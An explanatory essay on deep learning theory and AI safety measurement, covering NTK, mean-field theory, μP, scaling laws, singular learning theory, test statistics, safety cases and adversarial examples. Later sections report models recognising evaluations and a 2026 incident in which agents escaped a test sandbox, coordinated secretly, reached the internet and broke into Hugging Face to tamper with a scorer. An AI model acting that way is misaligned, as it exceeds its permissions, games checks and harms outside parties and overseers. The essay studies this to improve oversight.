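A benchmark can settle a narrow dispute quickly. In 1992, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released 223,000 images of handwritten digits for a competition, and researchers with very different methods could compare their results by a single number. Breiman could rank his own random forest below a support vector machine without anyone having to agree on why either method worked. The generalisation bounds of the time were too loose to rank methods this way.

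But researchers had long worked this way. Breiman described a community that had judged methods by predictive accuracy since the mid-1980s, and Shalizi (2023), in a draft history of machine learning, dates the field's present paradigm to about 1985–2000. Theory was gaining ground at NIPS in the same period, so benchmarks alone do not explain its decline after 2015.

Benchmark scores may have become more important as the field grew. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of empirical papers that used open data sets rose from 68% in 2014 to 91% in 2024. Referees with thousands of papers to assess would find scores easier to check than proofs, though nobody seems to have compared how long each takes. A score settles a dispute only if others can reproduce it. According to Coakley and colleagues, Raff reproduced 63.4% of 255 papers when he rewrote the programs from scratch.

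### Did computing budgets move research into companies?

Ahmed and colleagues argued in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that companies were coming to dominate the field because they controlled its computing power, data and skilled researchers. This fits the history of scaling laws, whose main early studies came from Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind. Few university mathematicians could afford to train a rival to Chinchilla, though they could prove theorems about its design.

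Industry influence explains the decline in theoretical papers less well. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. If company authors had been crowding out theory, theory's share of papers should have begun to recover, but it was still only 6% in 2024. Companies can also support research that offers guarantees, as Intel did when Rahimi developed his earlier method at one of its laboratories.

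Industry's share of conference papers may understate its influence, however. Coakley and colleagues suggest that firms have become more reluctant to publish work close to their products. If so, the most expensive training runs could shape what everyone else studies without adding to that share. It is still unclear whether money also changes what authors say they value. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the study of values to a wider range of computer science but leaves their relation to funding for future work.

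The effect of company budgets is hard to separate from the effect of scale. Larger models gave better results, which made large budgets more valuable, and companies with large budgets could then show that still larger models were better. Benchmarks were part of this process because researchers used them to decide what counted as better. A developer choosing how to spend the next million dollars could expect a measurable gain from more computing power, whereas a tighter generalisation bound would not have changed the model's test score.

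## Theory that predicts typical behaviour

While bounds on the generalisation gap were falling out of favour, other theorists were developing *average-case theory*, which describes the network that gradient descent typically produces from random starting weights. They let a network's width N, the number of units in each hidden layer, grow towards infinity because averages over very many units hardly fluctuate.

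### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, followed a network's predictions during training instead of its weights. A gradient step on one training example x′ also changes the prediction for any other input x. For small steps, the change is proportional to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here f(x) is the network's output for input x, and ∇f(x) lists how much that output would change with each parameter. Multiplying the lists for two inputs entry by entry and adding up the results gives K, the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK). If the outputs for the two inputs depend on the parameters in similar ways, K is large, and training on one input strongly affects the prediction for the other.

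In an ordinary network, K changes with the weights, which makes training hard to analyse. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the width grows, K approaches a fixed function and stays there throughout training. An infinitely wide network is therefore a kernel method, like the support vector machines that once displaced neural networks.

For squared loss, the equations have an exact solution. The error splits into separate patterns, and the error in pattern i shrinks as e^(−λᵢt), where t is training time and λᵢ is the strength of that pattern in the kernel. By t = 5, the error has fallen by more than 99% in a pattern with λ = 1, but by only about 5% in one with λ = 0.01. Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the weak patterns, which may be mostly noise.

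If every λ is positive, the training error falls to zero. LeCun had complained that researchers abandoned neural networks because nobody could prove that training would converge. This result proves that it does, at least for infinitely wide networks and inputs on a sphere. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) recounts that theorists later proved convergence for finite networks whose width grows as a fixed power of the number of examples. In these proofs, however, the weights hardly move during training.

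### What happens to a single weight

For a network with one hidden layer of N units and starting weights of about 1, the NTK limit divides the sum of the hidden units' contributions by √N. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) studies a limit that divides the sum by N instead and, in effect, raises the learning rate in proportion to N.

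| | NTK limit | Mean-field limit |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the output for one weight | about 1/√N | about 1/N |
| Learning rate | constant | proportional to N |
| Movement of one weight | about 1/√N | about 1 |
| The same, with 10,000 units | about 0.01 | about 1 |
| Change in the output from all units together | about 1 | about 1 |

Networks in both the NTK and mean-field limits learn, because their outputs change by a useful amount. In the NTK limit, each weight stays almost where it started, but many tiny movements add up to that change. In the mean-field limit, each weight moves by about as much as its original size.

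This matters because a hidden unit's weights determine its *feature*, the input pattern it responds to. In the NTK limit, the network combines features that are almost the same as the random ones it started with. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, demonstrated the difference on Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers. The lists for American cities and states were essentially random in the NTK limit, but separated into a group of cities and a group of states in a limit that allows features to change.

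The lower layers of an NTK network learn as well as the last one. Jacot and colleagues pointed out that the small changes in the lower layers together have a significant effect, and *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) gives a toy example in which they add up to a real change across a layer.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) attributes the freezing of features, which it calls *lazy training*, mainly to the scale of the network's output, not to width alone. Simon and colleagues repeated one of its experiments with only 200 hidden units, training the network to imitate a smaller one. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss fell while the weights barely moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the smaller network's features.

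### Treating units as a gas

Mei and colleagues treated the hidden units as particles in a gas, with each unit's weights giving the particle's position. They derived an equation for how the density of the gas changes during training. The true error is a convex function of this density, but training can still get stuck short of the best solution because particles can't jump from one place to another. After adding random noise and a penalty on large weights to the training steps, they proved that training converges close to the best solution in a number of steps that does not depend on N.

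Mei and colleagues tested the equation on a network with 800 hidden units, trained to separate two clouds of points in 40 dimensions with the same centre but different spreads. The distribution of the trained weights closely matched the equation's predictions. They stressed that such examples were not realistic, and their theory covered only one hidden layer. Others have since extended mean-field theory to deeper networks, but *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* still lists convergence at finite width under realistic assumptions as an open problem.

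### Tuning a large model on a small one

Yang and Hu classified how starting weights, outputs and learning rates can scale with width in networks of any depth. They proved that every choice that keeps training stable and lets the network learn leads either to changing features or to a fixed kernel, never both. The default in common software leads to a fixed kernel, because the learning rate must shrink as the network widens to keep the outputs from growing without bound.

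Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, show the problem in a network with n hidden units and output f(x) = (V·U)x, where x is a single number and U and V are lists of n weights. In the default set-up, the entries of U are about 1 in size and those of V about 1/√n. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V, where θ depends on the error. The output then gains θ(U·U)x, which is about θnx. With 8,192 hidden units, this gain is 32 times as large as with 256.

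Dividing the learning rate by n for both layers would stop the jump but leave U almost untrained. Yang and Hu's solution, *maximal-update parameterisation* (μP), starts V at about 1/n, divides its learning rate by n, and multiplies the learning rate for U by n. Both layers then affect the output by an amount independent of the width. For larger networks, μP gives each kind of layer its own starting scale and learning rate.

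With μP, developers can tune a small model's *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that training does not adjust, and copy them to a very large model. Trying hundreds of combinations on the large model itself would take too much compute. Under the default scaling, the best learning rate for an image classifier shifted by roughly a factor of ten as its width rose from 256 to 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192.

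Yang, Hu and colleagues tried this on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They reduced its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, and searched at random for good settings on the small model. The search used 7% as much computing as training the large model once. The table compares the large model trained with those settings to a new run using OpenAI's original settings and to OpenAI's published scores for a model about twice the size. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag whether it can choose a sensible continuation.

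| | 6.7 billion, transferred settings | 6.7 billion, original settings | 13 billion, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.98 | 2.03 | – |
| LAMBADA, no examples in the prompt | 73.5% | 70.8% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, several examples | 74.7% | 77.1% | 81.3% |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 72.0% | 66.7% | 70.9% |

Reducing the loss from 2.03 to 1.98 would otherwise take about 65% more computing power, based on Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050. But either of two other differences between the runs could account for some of the gain. The new run with the original settings used a different form of attention by mistake, and the model with transferred settings used more precise arithmetic because its training kept breaking down without it. Yang, Hu and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat the run.

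The small model is useful only if its best settings have already settled at their large-width values while its loss has not. If the loss had settled too, there would be no point in training the large model. The experiments showed that such widths exist, but nobody knew why. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths dates from 2026 and covers only networks without nonlinear steps.

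*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that many language models with published training recipes have used versions of μP. It also finds that the assumptions behind μP's scaling break down soon after training starts. Learning rates transferred well over long runs only with a particular form of weight decay, which counteracts μP's scaling later in training. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also notes that the benefit of transfer appears mainly early in training. So μP, the best-known application of this mathematics, works in practice partly for reasons outside the original theory.

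### Deriving the slope of a scaling law

A scaling law's exponent determines how much a developer gains from more data or a larger model, but Kaplan and Hoffmann could only measure it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes one popular explanation, which is that the loss follows a power law because the data already contain power laws. For example, a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank.

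*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the scaling exponent for data-limited training from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get farther apart, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer.

A rough calculation shows why two such numbers could be enough. Suppose the correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β). In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√D, so real correlations can be detected only up to about D^(1/(2β)) tokens apart. If the loss that a model could still remove by looking beyond n tokens falls as n^(−γ), that part of the loss falls with data as D^(−γ/(2β)).

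Cagnetta and colleagues' theory has no constants that could be adjusted to fit the measured losses. They report that it closely matched the results from GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models they trained from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories and another of Wikipedia articles. This is a much harder test than fitting a curve afterwards, though both collections are small and very different from the text that large developers use. Simon and colleagues count the work as progress but write that no theory can yet predict exponents robustly across realistic settings.

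### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that these results belong to a new science, which they call *learning mechanics*. They offer five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks without nonlinear steps, for example, learn the strongest patterns in the data first.
- Limits such as infinite width make large networks easier to analyse and still describe real ones usefully.
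- Simple measured laws, including scaling laws, describe overall quantities such as loss.
- Theorists can separate the effects of different hyperparameters, as with μP.
- Different networks trained on different tasks show similar behaviour and often develop similar internal representations.

The *edge of stability* is a less familiar measured law. Suppose the loss in one direction is ½sw², where w is a weight and s measures how sharply the loss curves. A gradient step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηs. If s is greater than 2/η, that multiplier is below −1, so w changes sign and grows in size at every step. When researchers train typical networks on all the data at every step, the sharpest curvature rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. A theory of why the rise stops matches experiments closely, but nobody has a quantitative explanation for the rise itself in realistic networks.

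One advantage of predicting typical behaviour instead of bounding the worst case is that experiments can contradict the predictions, which they cannot do for a vacuous bound. For example, μP would have failed its test if the best learning rate had kept shifting with width. Much of the programme also rests on the unproven belief that real networks are noisy approximations of infinite ones, which Simon and colleagues call the *Discretization Hypothesis*. They say it would be refuted by a benefit from finite size that cannot be had in any other way.

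Simon and colleagues argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and they want the theory to provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work". They also hope it will support mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. The results so far, though, mostly concern loss, training speed and stability, and they acknowledge that theory still plays little part in everyday deep learning.

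In *Quick Paper Review*, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan wrote that learning mechanics had mainly explained facts that people already knew. He accepted μP as an exception but argued that engineers could have found such rules by experiment or from a toy model. He also reported that engineers he had spoken to did not find the theory useful for language models, though the published training recipes that use μP suggest that at least some developers do. Chan's other objection is harder to answer. Even a successful learning mechanics would not reveal which algorithm a particular network had learned, so nobody could use it to audit that network.

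Within days, Chan partly changed his mind. He had thought μP was the achievement of one exceptional researcher, Greg Yang, but after more reading he saw that it grew out of earlier work on how signals pass through random networks. He now credited this tradition with cumulative progress and predictions that had proved correct in practice. He kept his main criticism, and still thought that a theory explaining why large networks generalise, or which features they learn, was a long way off. He also did not think that mean-field theory solved the problems raised by the random-label experiments or by Nagarajan and Kolter.

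### Singular learning theory

Some theorists chose their mathematics with safety in mind. In *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, Hoogland (2023) dismissed generalisation bounds and the NTK, and told alignment researchers to look instead at singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe.

Its central quantity is the *learning coefficient* λ, which measures how quickly the region of low loss around a minimum shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. If the region contains all nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, its volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches 0. For a single weight w with loss w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the region is wider and λ is 1/4. Adding a second weight that doesn't affect the loss leaves λ unchanged, because that weight can take any value. If the loss rises quadratically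 in every direction, a model with d weights has a λ of d/2, but neural networks have many directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss, so their λ can be far smaller.

Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates it in light of the data. After n examples, the learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

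nL + λ ln n

where L is the lowest average loss in the region. Suppose region A has a λ of 10, while region B has a λ of 50 but a loss that is lower by 0.01. The learner prefers A until 0.01n exceeds 40 ln n, at about 43,000 examples, and then switches to B. With little data it therefore favours the simpler solution, even if the network has enough parameters for a more complex one.

This could explain why large models need not overfit. In the classical Bayesian formula, the expected excess loss on new data is about d/(2n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of examples. For a million parameters and 50,000 examples, that is 10, which is too large to be useful. Watanabe's formula replaces d/2 with λ. If λ were 1,000, the excess would be only 0.02. Both formulas hold only for large amounts of data, so these numbers are only illustrative.

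Developers, however, train networks with gradient descent, which follows one path from one starting point and may never reach the region that a Bayesian learner would favour. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, acknowledges this gap and proposes making predictions for the Bayesian case and testing them on networks trained with gradient descent. Even if the predictions hold, the theory shows only that large models can generalise. It would still have to explain why the useful solutions are the ones with a low λ.

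A reader of Hoogland's 2023 essay objected that the theory could not yet predict interesting properties of real networks and was worse at this than the NTK. Researchers have since learned to estimate λ around the weights that training produces. In 2024, Hoogland and others tracked this estimate while training a small transformer on text. Changes in the estimate divided training into stages that coincided with changes in what the model could do, from predicting common pairs of tokens to continuing patterns from earlier in the text. This connects λ to real behaviour, but it was not a forecast, because the researchers interpreted the stages after training.

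In the safety argument, two models behave identically in training, but one has the values its developers wanted and the other is only pretending to, so they will behave differently once in use. Developers cannot distinguish them by their loss or test scores. Hoogland hopes that a theory of how data shapes a network's internal structure will let developers do so, and will eventually help them choose data that produce the values they want.

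Like LeCun, he draws on the history of the steam engine, but with a different emphasis. After a boiler explosion in Norwich killed ten people in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and called for research into the underlying theory. The practical measures were available decades before thermodynamics, so this history supports testing and safeguards at least as much as it supports theory.

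### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, wants to estimate how a particular network behaves, including how often it does something disastrous. Random testing misses very rare behaviour, and a proof about a large network may be too long to find. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed using *heuristic arguments* instead. A heuristic argument uses a network's structure to estimate a quantity, and treats parts of the calculation as independent until somebody points out a connection between them.

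Suppose a network produces a harmful output only if two internal conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in 10,000. With no known connection between them, a heuristic estimate assumes they are independent and puts the chance of both holding at one in 100 million. A million random tests would then have about a 1% chance of finding a case. If examining the weights shows that the second condition holds half the time when the first does, the estimate rises to one in 20,000. New information can overturn a heuristic estimate in this way but not a valid proof, though the estimate can be made without a proof.

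Mathematicians reason like this about prime numbers, often successfully, but they have no general rules for it. ARC is looking for such rules, and for an algorithm that applies them to neural networks. The difficulty is knowing when an estimate has taken enough of the network's structure into account. An estimate that overlooks a connection can make a dangerous network seem safe, as the first estimate in the example did.

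In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tested several methods for estimating how often small transformers would output a particular token that was too rare to appear in ordinary random sampling. Some methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, an approach closer to a heuristic argument. Others searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then corrected for the bias this introduced. Both kinds outperformed ordinary sampling, but the search methods did better.

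By late 2025, ARC had narrowed its immediate goal to estimating a network's average output more accurately than random sampling can with the same computing time. That would be a clear test of whether knowing a network's structure improves the estimate. To be useful for safety, the estimate would also need a realistic description of the inputs the network will receive and a definition of disaster precise enough to calculate with.

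## Test results and incidents: why measurement stopped being enough

Companies that build large language models mostly rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to use. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the approach that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted by then. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready. The developer tests for the capability and carries on if it finds nothing, so the approach depends heavily on how well a negative result shows that the capability is absent.

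### What a clean result proves

Suppose a developer runs n independent trials of a model and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. This is about forty times tighter than the 1.2 percentage points from Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the fact that no errors were observed. But if people use the model a million times a day, the limit still allows about 300 failures a day. Lowering it to one a day would take about three million trials without a failure.

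The 300 is an upper limit, and the model may never fail. But a model that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass all 10,000 trials about 90% of the time, and would then fail about ten times a day. That rate may be tolerable for rude replies but not for break-ins.

Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling at random, as ARC's researchers did with small transformers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses such a search to prove a lower bound on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. It treats the possible replies as a tree that branches at every token, so the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. The probabilities of the harmful replies found so far add up to a number that cannot exceed the true probability of harm. The algorithm uses the model's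 internal activity to guess where harmful replies are, and a bad guess makes the search less productive but doesn't invalidate the bound.

However, the result is a lower limit, so it can prove that a model is at least this dangerous but not that it is safe. It covers only one prompt and depends on a classifier or a person to decide which replies are harmful. Nazeri and colleagues still count trials to get an upper limit.

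### When use differs from the test

Like generalisation bounds, the 3/n formula assumes that the trials and the real uses come from the same distribution. When a model works alone for hours, this assumption can fail simply because the real tasks are longer than the trials. If each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, a ten-step task goes wrong about once in a thousand attempts, and a thousand-step task almost once in ten.

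In July 2026, OpenAI described incidents that had led it to pause internal use of a long-running model. It concluded that tests should match the kinds and lengths of tasks a model is given in practice. It then built new tests from the failures and found that improving the model's results on them also made the model behave more safely in use. This is good evidence that developers can repair tests, but they can do so only after a failure, so the method is safe only if the first failure does little harm.

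Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, argued that several models together, or one model inside a larger system, might cause a catastrophe that tests of a single model would miss, a gap that is harder to close. Kasirzadeh also argued that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, has limits that can undermine the safety assessments based on it.

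### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied this with OpenAI in September 2025. They counted how often a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, referred to being in an evaluation. After training meant to stop the models from scheming, the rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The models also misbehaved less, but Apollo Research warned that part of the improvement might come from recognising the tests.

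They also compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental run meant to improve its capabilities. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no safety training.

This was a single run, and the count leaves out any recognition that the model did not write down. Recognising a test also does not prove that a model behaves differently because of it. Even if it did, the effect on the statistics could be small. If a model recognised a random 20.6% of 10,000 tests and behaved well in all of those because it recognised them, the other 7,940 clean results would still limit its failure rate to about 3.8 in 10,000. Selective recognition would be more serious. Tests of extreme behaviour often need contrived situations, and a model that recognised just those tests could pass all of them without the developer learning anything about the cases that matter most.

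### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test measured the hacking skills of several models. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents, which are copies of a model that work on their own, were supposed to attempt the tasks separately and without internet access. Some of them found ways to leave each other messages, reach the internet and look for answers on other organisations' computers. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among those 198.

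*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI's premises by two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Many already had the answers but thought the scorer might reject those answers as cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the effort gained them nothing. Some agents refused to take part.

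The breach complicates the worry about models that recognise tests, because these agents recognised the test and broke the rules to pass it. The test also exaggerated the danger of ordinary use, which is the reverse of the usual concern. OpenAI had left out safeguards that protect its public products, and it later found that the standard ChatGPT set-up could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But the test itself harmed another company, and testing before release does not protect against harm done during the test.

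OpenAI also had earlier warnings. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs. Here OpenAI had the measurements it needed, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not receive them.

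### What one incident can show

A single incident can refute a claim that something cannot happen. The July incident showed that AI agents could coordinate an attack that no human had ordered.

An incident is weak evidence of how often such things happen. OpenAI made this point when it published six reports of misbehaviour in September, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The 1,200 agents, 700 of which were attackers, read each other's messages and adopted each other's goals. They were nowhere near 1,200 independent trials, so the result does not imply a failure rate of 58%. For the same reason, 10,000 clean trials of agents working separately would be weak evidence of what they might do once they could communicate.

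The cause is also hard to establish. OpenAI found that probing of its infrastructure and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and thought that training might have reinforced such behaviour. METR told The Decoder that to check this, investigators would need to run the models and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the data to see what changed. The investigation by METR and Redwood was much narrower and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check the claims in OpenAI's own report, so the hundredfold reduction is still only the company's figure.

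### Safety cases

If a clean test is weak evidence and an incident comes too late, a developer needs another way to justify going ahead. One answer is a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

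Under an if-then commitment, a developer can proceed until a test reveals a dangerous capability. With a safety case, the developer must give reasons to believe that the system is safe before proceeding, and a test that finds no dangerous capability is only part of the evidence. A mathematical proof can be another part, but the whole argument is not a proof.

The argument splits a broad claim into smaller ones. For example, a developer might claim that a training run will not harm outsiders because agents rarely try to escape, the *sandbox* (an isolated computing environment) stops most attempts, and a monitor catches most of the rest. If agents try in one run in 100 and each safeguard fails 1% of the time, the chance of an undetected escape is one in a million, provided the three events are independent. Writing this down lets a critic ask whether the events are independent and whether the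 monitor is switched on. In July, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the tests that led to the breach. In the made-up example, a missing monitor alone would raise the chance of an undetected escape to one in 10,000.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

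The guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should look for flawed training tasks and penalise models that exploit them. They should also measure how often models recognise tests and block a run if the rate crosses a set threshold. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, since rewarding or punishing it could teach the model to hide its reasoning from monitors. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a finished model in use.

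A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives more detail on who would make the decisions. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. These rules address the failure to act on warnings in May and June more directly than another test would.

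The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the proposal but doubted that the whole of it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried that it relies on listing risks, which leaves out any that nobody has thought of. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Blocked attempts are likely to be more common than successful ones, so developers could estimate their rate from fewer trials.

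By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later OpenAI proposal that would require companies to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a capability threshold. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on *perplexity* and other evaluations. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in a scaling law, so the loss of 1.94 nats per token that Hoffmann's formula predicted for Chinchilla is a perplexity of e^1.94, or about 7. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold.

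### The case for better measurement

Many of these measures improve testing and monitoring, which is arguably the realistic answer. Tests sometimes work. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its permissions. Developers can also proceed in stages. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards. But smaller runs may miss behaviour that appears only at the larger scale.

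Monitoring might have prevented the July breach. OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI made this claim after using what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at detecting such behaviour, and the next incident may look different. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has also found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

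Incidents also continued at first despite better safeguards. On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI published its plans for stronger security, a model in training got limited internet access through a gap in the network settings. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

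Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises a research fund backed by the UK AI Security Institute, argues that provable guarantees suit cases where a solution must withstand optimisation pressure. The July agents applied that pressure by repeatedly searching for a way out. Unlike a random test, a proof can cover every route they might try, within its assumptions.

A correct proof could also have failed to prevent the breach. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the sandbox let agents use an internal service for installing software, and the agents got out through unknown flaws in that service. A proof that agents could contact only that service might have remained correct throughout the attack. As with the collision-avoidance networks, the proven property would have been narrower than the one that mattered. A useful proof would have had to cover the service too, and somebody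 would have had to realise beforehand that it belonged in the specification.

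## Proofs about a particular trained network

Researchers began applying formal verification to neural networks because of a discovery about images, years before language models raised wider safety concerns. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. They succeeded with every picture they tried, on three kinds of network, and the changes were hard to see. In one set, the image network AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. They called the altered pictures *adversarial examples*.

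One of their networks for handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%. On a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, targeted changes with a typical size of 0.058 made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1, almost twice as large, gave an error rate of 0%, so testing with random noise would have missed the problem. Altered digits made for one network also fooled others between 2% and 87% of the time, so an attacker may not need access to the target network.

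Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of networks. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 values in a photograph by a weight of size 0.1 and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.001 in the direction that pushes the total towards the wrong answer, the total moves by about 15. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, so the total moves by only about 0.04. Goodfellow and his co-authors used this idea to generate adversarial examples quickly and train on them. Such training can defeat known attacks, but it does not show that no better attack exists.

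A proof can settle that question for a stated set of changes. The usual property is *local robustness*, which holds for an input x and a distance ε if the network gives the same answer for x and every x′ whose values each differ from those of x by at most ε. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If each may move one brightness step up or down, there are about 10^1,466 possible pictures, far too many to test. The property is easy to write because it uses the network's answer for the original picture as the standard, so nobody has to define what a cat looks like. That answer may be wrong, so a network can be provably robust on a picture it misclassifies.

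### Solving the network exactly

Reluplex, the method that Katz and colleagues applied to the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, checks a property of a network by searching for a counterexample. It writes each layer as linear equations, adds the condition that the property is false, and looks for values that satisfy all of these constraints. If there are none, the property holds.

A system of only linear equations and inequalities would be easy to solve with the *simplex* algorithm, which dates from the 1940s. ReLU units make the problem hard because each has two linear cases. A unit outputs 0 if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. The 300 units of an ACAS Xu network therefore have 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

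A very small network shows how the cases work:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The first unit always outputs x, because x is never negative. If x is at most 1, the second unit outputs 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is above 1, y equals x − (x − 1), which is 1. Neither case reaches 1.5, so the claim is true. The exact range of y is 0 to 1.

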